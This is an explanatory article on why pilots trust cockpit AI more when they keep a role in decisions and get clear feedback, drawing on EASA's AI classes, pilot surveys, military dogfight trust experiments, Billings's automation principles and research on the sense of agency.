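# Why pilots trust automation more when they stay in the decision loop and get clear feedback

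## Trust, feedback and the decision loop in a cockpit

Cockpit automation is equipment that takes over part of the work of flying. An autopilot holds course and altitude, a flight management computer calculates the route, and warning systems detect terrain and other aircraft. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied for decades what makes pilots trust this equipment and when they should trust it.

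Trust is harder to establish when automation uses artificial intelligence. Engineers can trace a conventional autopilot's behaviour to rules that somebody wrote, but a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data, and classroom training can't teach pilots to follow its calculations. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, argues that pilots will therefore need additional explanation, and that they will reject advice from a system they have not come to trust.

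In studies and surveys, pilots trusted cockpit AI more when they kept a part in decisions and the system clearly showed what it was doing. Having a role in decisions is different from having information about the system, and neither is the same as using the system safely.

### One diversion, four stages

When a storm closes an airliner's destination airport, the crew has to find another and fly there. The EUROCONTROL paper describes a prototype assistant for this job, from a European research project called HAIKU. The assistant weighs runway length against aircraft category and fuel against distance, and considers passengers' onward connections. The crew negotiates with it over the best solution and stays in charge throughout. In 2025 the design was still at an early stage, with simulator trials using licensed pilots.

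In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a way of dividing up such work that most later schemes borrow from. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, summarises it in *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). The model has four stages, each matching a step in how people process information:

- gathering information (sensing and registering data);
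- analysing it (holding it in memory and drawing inferences);
- choosing among the alternatives;
- carrying out the choice.

A designer can automate each stage separately, to a low or high level, so an aircraft has no single level of automation. For example, a diversion assistant might collect and analyse all the data itself, leave the choice entirely to the crew, and then fly the new route automatically.

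The other vocabulary that recurs in this field concerns the pilot's place in the decision loop, the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until the human approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while the human receives status updates, gives guidance and supervises. With a human out of the loop, the system observes and acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. For the diversion, the differences come out roughly like this:

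| Stage | Pilot in the loop | Pilot on the loop | Pilot out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the weather, fuel and runway data and asks for more | Watches the data for gaps or stale reports | Gets no data, or has stopped looking at it |
| Analysing | Checks the system's ranking of airports against an estimate of their own | Follows the ranking as it changes | Has no picture of which airports are still within reach |
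| Choosing | Picks an airport or approves a proposal; nothing happens before that | Sees which airport the system has chosen and can veto it | Has no say, and may learn of the choice afterwards |
| Acting | Flies the new route or authorises the system to fly it | Monitors the turn and descent, ready to intervene | Does nothing, or has to reconstruct the situation if control suddenly comes back |

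Which arrangement is practical depends largely on the time available. Hobbs and Li recommend keeping the human in the loop for discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. That usually includes a diversion, but not avoiding a collision two seconds away.

The last column of the table covers two situations that are easy to confuse. The designer may have left the pilot no role, or the pilot may have a role on paper but have lost track of what is going on, so that pressing "accept" is a formality. The risk is greater when the system has already narrowed the options. EASA's concept paper allows a decision aid to present only a subset of the possible options, and a pilot shown three airports cannot weigh a fourth that never appeared on the screen. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, written for a conference of aviation authorities in September,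 EASA (2026) concedes that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough. It also asks for training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover, and for a human role that is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

### What counts as feedback

Feedback here means the information a system gives the pilot about its state, actions, intentions and confidence. During the diversion, it could include the age of the weather report behind the ranking (state), a notice that the new route is in the flight computer (action), the point where the descent will begin (intention), and a sign that the top airport beats the next one only narrowly (confidence). Transparency is how well this feedback lets the pilot understand the system and predict what it will do.

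EASA's related term is explainability, the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. What is suitable depends on the audience. Engineers and accident investigators want to see the inner workings, while a pilot in a storm wants to know what the system is about to do and whether its reasons are sound.

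Hobbs and Li advise designers to balance what an automated system displays, because explanations can distract the pilot or produce too much trust. Their example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses no machine learning and takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. Much of the system's predictability comes from its single, simple manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull up, which pilots can learn once. A diversion adviser that weighs a dozen factors has no comparably simple behaviour to learn, so its predictability depends far more on what it displays.

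### EASA's classes of AI assistance

EASA certifies aircraft and equipment for the European Union, and European designers of cockpit AI now work with its classes. Issue 02 sorts systems by the function they perform and by how much authority the user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The diversion examples in the last column are illustrations that do not come from EASA.

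| Class | What the system does | User's authority | In a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | Displays weather and fuel margins for each airport |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the decision | Full | Proposes a shortlist from which the crew chooses |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with decisions under the user's direction | Full | Flies the new route after the crew has chosen it |
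| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, and shares out tasks as things change | Partial | Discusses the options, then takes on the rerouting while the crew handles a technical fault |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; a person can override it for safety | Limited, upon alerting | Diverts the aircraft and alerts a remote supervisor |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | Diverts with nobody watching |

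These classes do not correspond exactly to being in, on or out of the loop, and the mismatch causes problems in class 2A. EASA includes in 2A a system that configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided to land, which keeps the pilot in the loop. It also includes a system that decides, at the height where a crew must either land or break off, to continue with an automatic landing unless the pilot overrides it. The pilot is then on the loop, but EASA still counts the authority as "full", as in the first case, because the pilot can cross-check and reverse everything. A result about trust in "a 2A system" therefore does not show whether the pilots approved its decisions or only had the chance to stop them.

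EASA also assigns each system the highest class that its capabilities reach. That class stays the same in cruise, on approach and after a partial failure, although the pilot's part in decisions may change from one minute to the next.

The pilot's authority and the feedback the pilot gets can move in opposite directions. A 2A system has to give informative feedback on what it decides and does, but EASA does not require it to share the pilot's picture of the situation. At 2B the pilot gives up some authority, and EASA calls communication paramount. According to the EUROCONTROL paper, the step from 2A to 2B is also where systems depart from present-day cockpits. A study that compared the two classes would have changed both the pilot's involvement and the feedback.

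EASA is still developing the scheme. In June, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. EASA's September conference paper still listed the document as a proposal and described four broad levels instead of three, adding a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. The concept papers are not binding. A formal proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, sets out draft specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add them to the regulations for each branch of aviation.

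### Trust, reliability and reliance

In everyday speech, people use "reliability", "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. Trust, by the usual definition, which Hobbs and Li adopt, is a person's attitude of expecting the system to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the pilot's behaviour, such as following the system's advice or leaving it in control.

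The "stated conditions" are an essential part of reliability. EASA requires designers to define an operational domain, the range of weather, geography and other circumstances they built the system for. A diversion adviser might rank airports very well in European winter storms but badly in a tropical cyclone season that its training data hardly covered, and a single overall percentage would hide the difference. Machine learning also changes what reliability means for software. In conventional safety assessment, EASA explains, only hardware fails at random, and engineers do not quantify the reliability of software but rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out. A learned model is statistical, so it gives wrong answers at some rate even when it is working normally.

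Trust can collapse while reliability stays almost where it was. Hobbs and Li credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots between its introduction on the F-16 in 2014 and their paper of 2023. Yet in a study they cite, one pilot expected that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. One error in thousands of flights barely changes a failure rate. (This was one pilot's prediction about colleagues, not an observation of what they did.)

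Reliance can also rise without trust. Hobbs and Li point out that operators may rely on automation more when their workload is high. A crew dealing with an engine fire may accept the first airport on the list because nobody is free to check it. An observer could easily mistake their compliance for trust.

A warning system can catch every real danger and still go unused if it also sounds on many harmless occasions. Hobbs and Li note that frequent false alarms can lead users to turn a system off.

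### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published one of the standard questionnaires on trust in automation. It has twelve statements, some expressing trust and some suspicion, each rated on a seven-point scale. The Human-Computer Trust Scale is shorter, with nine statements rated on five-point scales. They cover the system's competence, its apparent benevolence, the risk of using it, and the legal and technical safeguards around it. The trust score is the average of the answers.

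A trust questionnaire measures different things depending on when pilots complete it. Their answers reflect a general disposition and whatever they have heard before they use the system, but experience after twenty flights. Hobbs and Li distinguish this learned trust from dispositional trust, which comes from personality and culture, and situational trust, which depends on current circumstances. Pilots who have watched a demonstration video and pilots who have flown with the system may therefore report different kinds of trust on the same form.

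To measure trust during a task, the experimenter stops the simulator, or prompts the pilot every few minutes, and asks for a single trust rating. These ratings can show the drop in trust after a mistake and the recovery that follows, which a form at the end of the session would average out. But asking interrupts the task, and a pilot who has just had to think about trusting the system may start to watch it more closely.

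Gaze and takeovers are measures of behaviour rather than opinion. An eye tracker shows how often the pilot looks at the raw weather data behind the system's ranking. Researchers tend to interpret fewer checks as more trust, but fatigue or a heavy workload would also reduce checking. A pilot who takes over, by disconnecting the system or overriding its choice, may distrust it, but may equally be responding correctly to an error or keeping up manual skills. Both measures concern reliance and monitoring, so researchers have to infer trust from them.

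None of these measures shows by itself that people use a system safely, and the questionnaire score is the easiest to over-interpret. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale mean. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about payment by face, and also asked them to pick one of seven phrases ranging from complete distrust to complete trust. The researchers had to merge the seven phrases into four groups before the differences in scores held up in both samples, which is a reason for caution about differences of a few tenths of a point between cockpit displays. They also treat the top answer, "I trust it completely", as a possible warning sign, but they assumed this and did not test it. The respondents were members of the public who had watched a short video, and nobody observed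 them using a system. Beltrão and colleagues say it is uncertain how far a stated disposition carries over into actual behaviour.

A crew's trust score can diverge from its safety record, as an invented example shows. Suppose a diversion adviser proposes an unsuitable airport in 5 out of 100 cases. One crew trusts it completely, accepts every proposal and makes 5 bad diversions. A second crew trusts it with reservations and checks its proposals. This crew catches 4 of the 5 errors and makes 1 bad diversion, but it also needlessly rejects 6 good proposals in favor of safe airports farther away. A third crew distrusts the adviser, ignores it and chooses badly 10 times under pressure. The first crew would give the highest trust score and the third the lowest, but the second has the best safety record. To see that, a researcher needs to know whether the system was right in each case and what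 the crew did.

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. A pilot with calibrated trust would accept the airport the adviser recommends where the system performs well and question it where the system performs badly.

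## What studies of pilots and AI have found

Pilots almost unanimously say they want to be able to overrule an AI system and to know what it is doing. There is much less evidence that they trust a system more once they have both. Most of it comes from questionnaires about AI in general or about imagined systems, though there are also a few experiments in military aviation. In the experiment that most directly reports a rise in trust, pilots got help monitoring an autonomous agent, but nothing in the published summary suggests that they got more say over what the agent did.

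### A trust experiment in live air combat

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) starts from the problem of divided attention. If an autopilot can fly a fighter through a dogfight, the pilot has time for the rest of the mission, but still has to watch the autopilot in case it does something dangerous, and each job takes attention away from the other.

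The pilots rode in real aircraft that flew real combat manoeuvres, and the researchers simulated only the autonomous agent's control of the aircraft. The pilots worked on non-flying tasks in the combat scenario with and without a new "attention calibration system", an aid for dividing attention between the agent and everything else. The researchers recorded eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the aid switched on, task performance and trust rose and workload fell. The abstract doesn't include participant numbers, the trust scale or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much trust rose.

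When Smith and Schnell describe flights with the system "in the loop", they mean flights with the attention aid. The phrase does not mean that pilots approved the agent's decisions on those flights and only watched on the others, so the experiment does not by itself show that decision authority raises trust. The result fits better with the idea that support for monitoring raises trust, though the mechanism is uncertain. The aid could work by giving pilots information about the agent or about their own behavior, for instance that they had stopped looking at the agent.

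It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Pilots improved only on the non-flying tasks, and a pilot who simply stopped checking the agent would probably do better at those too. The agent's control was simulated, so the pilots' trust cannot be compared with the error rate of a real dogfighting AI.

### How Air Combat Evolution approached the measurement of trust

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), partly funded the experiment. Its aims, listed on the page DARPA's *ACE*, include measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting human trust in combat autonomy. Under ACE, the pilot would set the strategy, pick the targets and choose the weapons while the autonomous system handled the manoeuvring. The pilot would therefore be in the loop for the conduct of the battle but on the loop, in a supervisory role,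 for each turn of the aircraft.

Schnell's laboratory at Iowa did some of the flying. The University of Iowa (2026) describes its L-29 jets as Czechoslovak trainers from the 1950s that engineers can modify to mimic other aircraft, such as the F-16. According to DVIDS, the American military's media service, the L-29s spent thirty days at Edwards Air Force Base supporting Have Fortitude, a Test Pilot School project on trust in autonomy that contributed to ACE.

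The laboratory had already published a way of measuring trust in flight. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, do not mention ACE in their abstract, but the job they gave their pilots is the one ACE envisages. Nine evaluation pilots each acted as mission manager while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight, in an experiment made up of nine live-flight scenarios. The researchers took three signals as possible signs of trust:

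- whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy;
- the cross-check ratio, a measure of how much the pilot looked over to check on it;
- the pilot's mental workload, computed in real time.

The researchers then checked these signals against conventional trust questionnaires and reported that the questionnaire results supported the signals. They could not yet tell whether the measured trust was appropriate, too high or too low, and left that for later work.

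Sorting it requires knowing how good the agent is and how good the pilot would be without it. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation from the company SoarTech, uses a definition by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada that needs three probabilities. P(auto) is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, P(man) is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and P(trust) is the pilot's own estimate of P(auto). Then:

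- over-trust means P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto);
- under-trust means P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto).

Suppose the agent wins 60% of engagements and the pilot would win 70%. A pilot who believes the agent wins 80% of the time will hand over a fight they should have kept. A pilot who believes it wins 65% of the time is also too optimistic but keeps the controls, which isn't over-trust here because the definition covers only mistakes that put the wrong party in charge.

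SoarTech planned to estimate the pilot's trust during the fight from heart rate, skin conductance, eye tracking, takeovers and attention to other tasks. A third party would rate the agent from its record in similar situations. When the pilot's trust and the agent's rating diverged, the display would prompt the pilot, sometimes to trust the agent less. In a virtual-reality cockpit, pilots tried an indicator that showed whether the agent assessed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. There was also an estimate of the chance of winning within 30 seconds, and a warning of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the position indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor adds that it has to be reliable to be useful. The turn warning was not fully working when the pilots tried it. The agent also revised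 its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow.

Workload is probably the weakest of Highland's three signals. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a thesis from the same laboratory, Thompson (2022) set out to find which features of a fight drive the pilot's workload while an AI flies. The candidates included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information in the cockpit. If workload rises because an opponent is closing in, a researcher can infer little from the increase about the pilot's trust in the AI.

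### What airline pilots ask for

Airline pilots fly very different missions, and the evidence about them is mostly opinion. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 220 pilots, conducted between November 2024 and August 2025. Three quarters were airline captains or first officers, and about 40% had logged more than 10,000 hours. The survey's introduction gave the enhanced ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews to terrain, as an example of simple AI already in use. Many engineers would call that system conventional automation, and some respondents may have had it in mind when they answered.

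The answers ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which fits awkwardly with questions that begin with "how much" or "how important". The table shortens the questions and combines the two answers at each end of the scale. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Question | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of being able to override AI and staying informed and engaged | 93% | 6% | 1% |
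| Importance of training on the specific AI system | 83% | 13% | 5% |
| Importance of understanding how AI makes decisions | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Trust in AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Confidence that AI can make accurate and timely decisions | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| Confidence in the safety and reliability of AI | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| Trust in an AI agent to prevent a mistake without the pilot's intervention | 25% | 39% | 36% |
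| Trust in an AI agent's decision as much as a human's | 17% | 36% | 47% |

These figures are lower than some of those in the paper's text. Miller and colleagues write that 73% of pilots believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions and that 71% believe in its safety and reliability, but those totals count neutral answers as favourable. For the question about preventing mistakes, they instead count neutral answers as a lack of trust. In the paper's data, only about a third of the pilots expressed confidence in AI's decisions or its safety.

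In the most relevant comparison, 52% of respondents trust AI to assist, but only 25% of the same group trust it to prevent a mistake without their intervention. The difference is in the direction one would expect if involvement mattered, but the questions also differ in other ways. The first is about help in general, which could include a terrain warning, while the second is about an "AI agent" that catches errors.

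The survey question behind the 93% figure asked about overriding the AI, being informed and being engaged, all at once. A pilot who cares only about the override would give the same answer as one who cares only about information, so we can't tell from the result whether control or feedback matters more. The question also measured how important these things are to pilots, not how much trust they produce. A pilot may insist on an override because they distrust the system, and still distrust it after getting one.

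### A go-around that the pilot can override

EASA's survey gave aviation professionals a specific system to judge. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 people who work with AI or are affected by it at work. The survey, which closed in January 2024, was open to engineers, regulators and other staff as well as pilots. EASA circulated it among its own AI community, so the respondents probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance in eight hypothetical situations on seven-point scales. The survey defined trust as the belief that something is safe and reliable, which is closer to perceived reliability than to the usual definition of trust.

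In one case, respondents imagined landing an airliner with an AI assistant trained to recognise situations that call for a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). The assistant continuously estimates how likely a go-around is. When the estimate is about to cross a threshold, it sounds a warning and starts the manoeuvre by itself. The pilot is on the loop and can override the assistant, but has very little time to do so.

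Of the 200 people who answered the question on trust, 59% felt at least a bit of trust that the system's decisions would be sound and at least as safe as manual flying. Of the 188 who answered the question on acceptance, only half would accept the automatic takeover to some degree, while 34% would not and 16% had no opinion. The gap between the mean scores was modest (4.50 for trust and 4.27 for acceptance), and slightly different groups answered the two questions. But the gap suggests that some people who trusted the system's decisions did not want it to act first.

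Respondents who rejected the system could explain why, and Berlenga sorted their comments into 330 items. Of these, 49 concerned the need for human oversight, 35 accountability, 21 explainability and 12 human command and control. The scenario already included an override, so a veto was evidently not enough for these respondents. One pointed out that a pilot may sensibly continue an approach when a single limit has been exceeded, and expected the system to cause more go-arounds. Only opponents gave reasons, and one person could contribute several items, so the counts don't show how common each view was among all 231 respondents.

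Two of the other cases involved air traffic controllers. The case in which AI replaced the controller, who then risked losing their skills, got the lowest overall rating of the eight. A case in which the system worked in a team with a human got the second highest, 4.71 out of 7. These ratings fit the idea that people prefer to keep a role in the work, although raters of the first case also had to imagine losing their skills, which few people would like.

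Trust can also be low for reasons unrelated to who makes the decisions. In another case, an AI system monitored a pilot's physiological data to assess workload, and trust averaged only 3.86. Respondents worried about privacy, and some expected employers to use the data against pilots. An override or a better explanation of the system's calculations would not remove these worries.

Acceptance of AI averaged 4.34 out of 7 across all the cases and trust averaged 4.28, both only slightly above the midpoint. EASA (2025) gave the average acceptance as 4.4 when it announced the results, but that figure is the mean of comfort, trust and acceptance combined.

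### Keeping control but losing a colleague

Airlines and manufacturers are also discussing flights with fewer pilots, which would make the remaining pilots more dependent on automation. For *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) surveyed 125 active, former and prospective commercial pilots about two versions. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot rests outside the cockpit during cruise while the other stays on duty. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board for the whole flight.

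Mean acceptance was low for both versions, at 2.12 for the first and 1.59 for the second on a five-point scale. Overall, 101 of the 125 respondents rejected reduced crews. In their written answers, respondents' main concern was safety in emergencies. They also cited workload, fatigue and the loss of a second person to cross-check decisions. Pilots' associations have raised similar objections. Respondents who could imagine accepting a colleague resting during cruise set conditions, including very reliable automation and transparent system behaviour.

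The respondents objected to losing a human colleague. Many wrote that automation was useful support but could not replace a second pilot. A single pilot would still be in command, so a loss of authority to a machine can't explain the low scores.

Pilots who trusted automation more were also more willing to fly with a reduced crew. The rank correlation was 0.32, so trust accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how pilots ranked on acceptance. Kranich and colleagues call trust a key determinant of acceptance but acknowledge that a survey at a single point in time limits what they can conclude about causes. Older pilots were somewhat less accepting, while neither flight experience nor worry about losing one's job was significantly related to acceptance.

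Pilots may care less about human control when the automated aircraft is someone else's. *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* (Ryan, 2026) reports on a small survey of student pilots whose willingness to fly did not change significantly with how nearby drones were controlled. However, a small survey can easily miss a real difference, and a drone in neighbouring airspace is very different from an assistant in one's own cockpit.

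### What pilots do when the system is in front of them

All of these surveys record what people say, and people do not always use automation the way their answers suggest. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared self-reported trust with behavior in 17 active-duty military aviators, who completed four trials on a computer test that simulates the multitasking of a cockpit. The researchers measured the aviators' general disposition to trust automation, their trust at the time and their use of it. They found what they call a "belief-behavior gap" and concluded that self-reports alone are not enough to predict whether aviators will use automation.

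This is hard to reconcile with the result from the Iowa dogfights, where the behavioural signals agreed with the questionnaires well enough for Highland and colleagues to treat the questionnaires as confirmation. The setting may explain the difference, since misplaced trust has much more serious consequences in a live dogfight than in a computer test. The difference may also be chance, as one study had 17 people and the other had nine. Either way, a pilot's statement that they would trust a system they could override is weak evidence of how they would use it in difficult conditions.

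Two recent trials recorded how working pilots used AI assistants. The first was a joint project of Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes an iPad assistant that searches manuals and checklists for pages relevant to a fault and can return guidance within seconds. Twenty-four pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25 through two emergency scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The team was studying how it affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of obscure failures. One member of the test team said the flights also helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. The researchers were still analysing the results when Stanford published its account.

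The second trial took place in a cockpit simulator at the German Aerospace Centre between 29 September and 30 October 2025, as part of a European project called JARVIS. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, reports that 21 commercial pilots took part. The assistant followed air traffic control instructions during taxi and take-off, supported decisions in cruise and helped prepare for arrival. Each pilot flew each phase with and without the assistant. The team tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions and asked afterwards how far they trusted the assistant. One stated aim was to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI before they trust it enough. The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS reported on the trial.

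The Stanford and JARVIS trials both compare flying with an assistant to flying without one, and neither is described as varying the pilot's authority between flights. Their results should therefore show whether an assistant helps and what pilots do with its advice, but probably not whether pilots would trust it less if it made the decisions itself. Another USAARL experiment did vary the pilot's authority, and trust depended mainly on whether the handoff between person and automation was voluntary.

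## The view that pilots trust what they can control

If pilots' trust depends on whether they hand over control voluntarily, one simple explanation is that they trust what they can control. A pilot who can direct a system, correct it or refuse its advice has less to fear from its mistakes, and may also feel that its work is partly their own. In aviation, though, the argument for pilot control was originally based on pilots' responsibility rather than their trust.

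### Billings's principles

Charles Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, set out the argument for NASA when highly automated airliners with two-pilot crews had been flying for ten years. American accident rates had stayed level or fallen over that time, but several accidents and a larger number of incidents had involved poor interaction between crews and automation. His starting point is that the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and that American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to match. He derives the rest from this:

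- To carry the responsibility, the pilot must be in command.
- To command, the pilot must be involved, with an active role in the operation.
- To be involved, the pilot must be informed, because without a continuing flow of information "involvement becomes random".
- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail in ways nobody predicted.
- The automation must therefore be predictable, since a pilot recognises a failure as a departure from normal behaviour.

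Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilot too, because people also fail, and that each should know what the other intends.

In Billings's scheme, control depends on feedback, because pilots need information to be involved and need to be involved to command. They can be involved without approving every action. Billings accepts an active role in managing the people or machines that control the aircraft, so a pilot who programs a route and supervises the autopilot could meet his requirement while being on the loop for each turn.

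Someone who will be blamed for a decision has good reason to be wary of a system that can make it without them. This is a reason to expect pilots to trust a system more if they command it, although the principles themselves do not imply that they will.

Billings also thought that pilots had earned their central role. Weather is unpredictable, and aircraft sometimes fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically at Sioux City in 1989. People can reason by analogy when they face a problem outside their experience, while computers, he wrote, could learn from experience only in narrow and well-understood domains. Machine learning has weakened his claim about computers, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on it.

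### What the pilots' associations ask for

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) apply similar reasoning to AI in their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They ask that an AI system present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome. It should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot then decides which option to take, if any, and starts the action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output.

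The associations' main reason is accountability. They argue that as long as pilots answer for the outcome, they need matching control, understanding and authority. They also expect that sharing decisions with an AI would make it unclear who is liable, and that people might then act to shift the blame instead of making the best decision.

These demands are stricter than EASA's scheme. A class 1B assistant that proposes a shortlist would meet them if it explained its choices. A class 2A system that continues with an automatic landing unless the pilot intervenes would not, because the pilot does not start the action. The automatic go-around in EASA's survey would not meet them either. The demands also seem to rule out all class 2B systems, in which the pilot has only partial authority.

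The associations want AI to have no more authority than "any normal aircraft system", but some normal systems already have a lot of it. In 1991, Billings described fly-by-wire airliners whose envelope protection stops pilots from flying outside set limits.

The associations write that trust should come from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training, and do not claim that control produces it. They object to regulators' promoting trust in AI as a "branding exercise", and want pilots to trust a system only as much as its abilities justify. The paper is good evidence of what organised pilots want, and their interest in keeping pilots in charge is obvious, but the claim that control raises trust needs other evidence.

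### Limiting harm and choosing the goal

The simplest mechanism is that a veto limits the damage a bad recommendation can do. The invented diversion adviser was equally reliable for every crew, but its errors did far less harm to the crew that checked its proposals. Since trust concerns situations where a person could be harmed, pilots would plausibly feel more comfortable with a system whose errors they can stop.

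The protection depends on the pilot noticing the error in time, which pilots often fail to do. The crew that checked also turned down some good proposals. If the more distant airports had also been dangerous, for instance because fuel was short, the veto could have done more harm than good.

Control over the goal applies earlier in the process. "Best airport" could mean the nearest one, the one closest to a hospital, or the one with the best onward connections. If the captain has a seriously ill passenger and the adviser is optimising for connections, its proposal will look like a poor choice even if the calculation is correct. A captain who has told it to put medical care first can judge the proposal by the same goal the adviser used, and has less reason to override it.

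Billings mentions two accidents that show how much the goal matters, one involving an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and the other an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore. In each case the automation worked as its designers intended, but in a mode incompatible with safe flight in the circumstances. Letting the pilot set the goal would not remove this danger, since a pilot can select the wrong mode or forget which one is active. It is reasonable to expect pilots to trust a system more when it pursues their own goal, but neither the accidents nor Billings's principles test that.

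### The sense of agency

The third mechanism is psychological. People usually feel that they caused the results of their actions, a feeling psychologists call the sense of agency. If automation weakens this feeling, pilots may come to see the aircraft's behaviour as something that happens to them and be less willing to accept it.

Researchers can measure agency by asking people how much control they felt, but people may answer with what they think they ought to feel. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When a person deliberately presses a key and a tone follows, the gap between the two seems shorter than it does after a similar movement the person did not intend. The researcher subtracts the real delay from the judged delay, so someone who judges a gap of 1,500 milliseconds to be 1,300 has a binding score of −200. Researchers take a more negative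 score as a sign of stronger agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the idea in a simulated flight task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, watched an aircraft follow its planned path. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the system always detected the conflict, but the researchers varied who or what chose a new heading, set it on the autopilot and engaged it.

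| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | System | Participant | Participant |
| Third | System | System | Participant |
| Highest | System | System | System |

After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, participants received a message indicating whether they were clear of the conflict. They estimated the delay after each of nine trials at each level, and then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

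With each step up in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and felt less responsible for the manoeuvre. Within individuals, the correlation between judged delay and felt causation averaged −0.84. The effect on judged time appeared at the two longer delays but not at 750 milliseconds.

At the third level, which is the most relevant to AI advisers, participants pressed the button that put the system's choice into effect, so by the usual definition they were in the loop. Yet they felt less agency than when they also set the heading, and even less than when they chose it themselves. Pressing an "accept" button evidently does not feel the same as making the decision. The number of options may also matter. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives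 and the least when they had only one. The pilots' associations can use this finding as a psychological argument for asking for options instead of a single answer.

However, Berberian and colleagues did not measure trust, and they tested only a few people, none of them pilots. The ratings are also less surprising than the time judgements, because people who did less and then reported causing less were describing what happened.

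Later work suggests that agency does not fall steadily as automation increases. Pagliari and colleagues report a game in which the computer ignored the player's wrong commands. When a delay made the game hard, players felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, cite a similar finding by Ueda and colleagues in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021). Agency rose with low and medium levels of assistance and fell only when automation passed 90%, although performance kept improving. This is probably because people feel in control when they get the result they wanted, as long as they can still credit themselves with it.

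Automation can also restore some of the operator's feeling of control without giving back any authority. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with an aircraft supervision task in which messages told participants what the system was about to do but did not let them veto it. The messages improved acceptance of the system and performance, and Vantrepotte and colleagues, who include a member of the same team, add that they improved the sense of agency. The abstract gives no participant numbers or effect sizes. The result fits the theory that people feel more agency over an event when they have its purpose in mind beforehand, but it fits equally well with the idea that feedback makes a system predictable.

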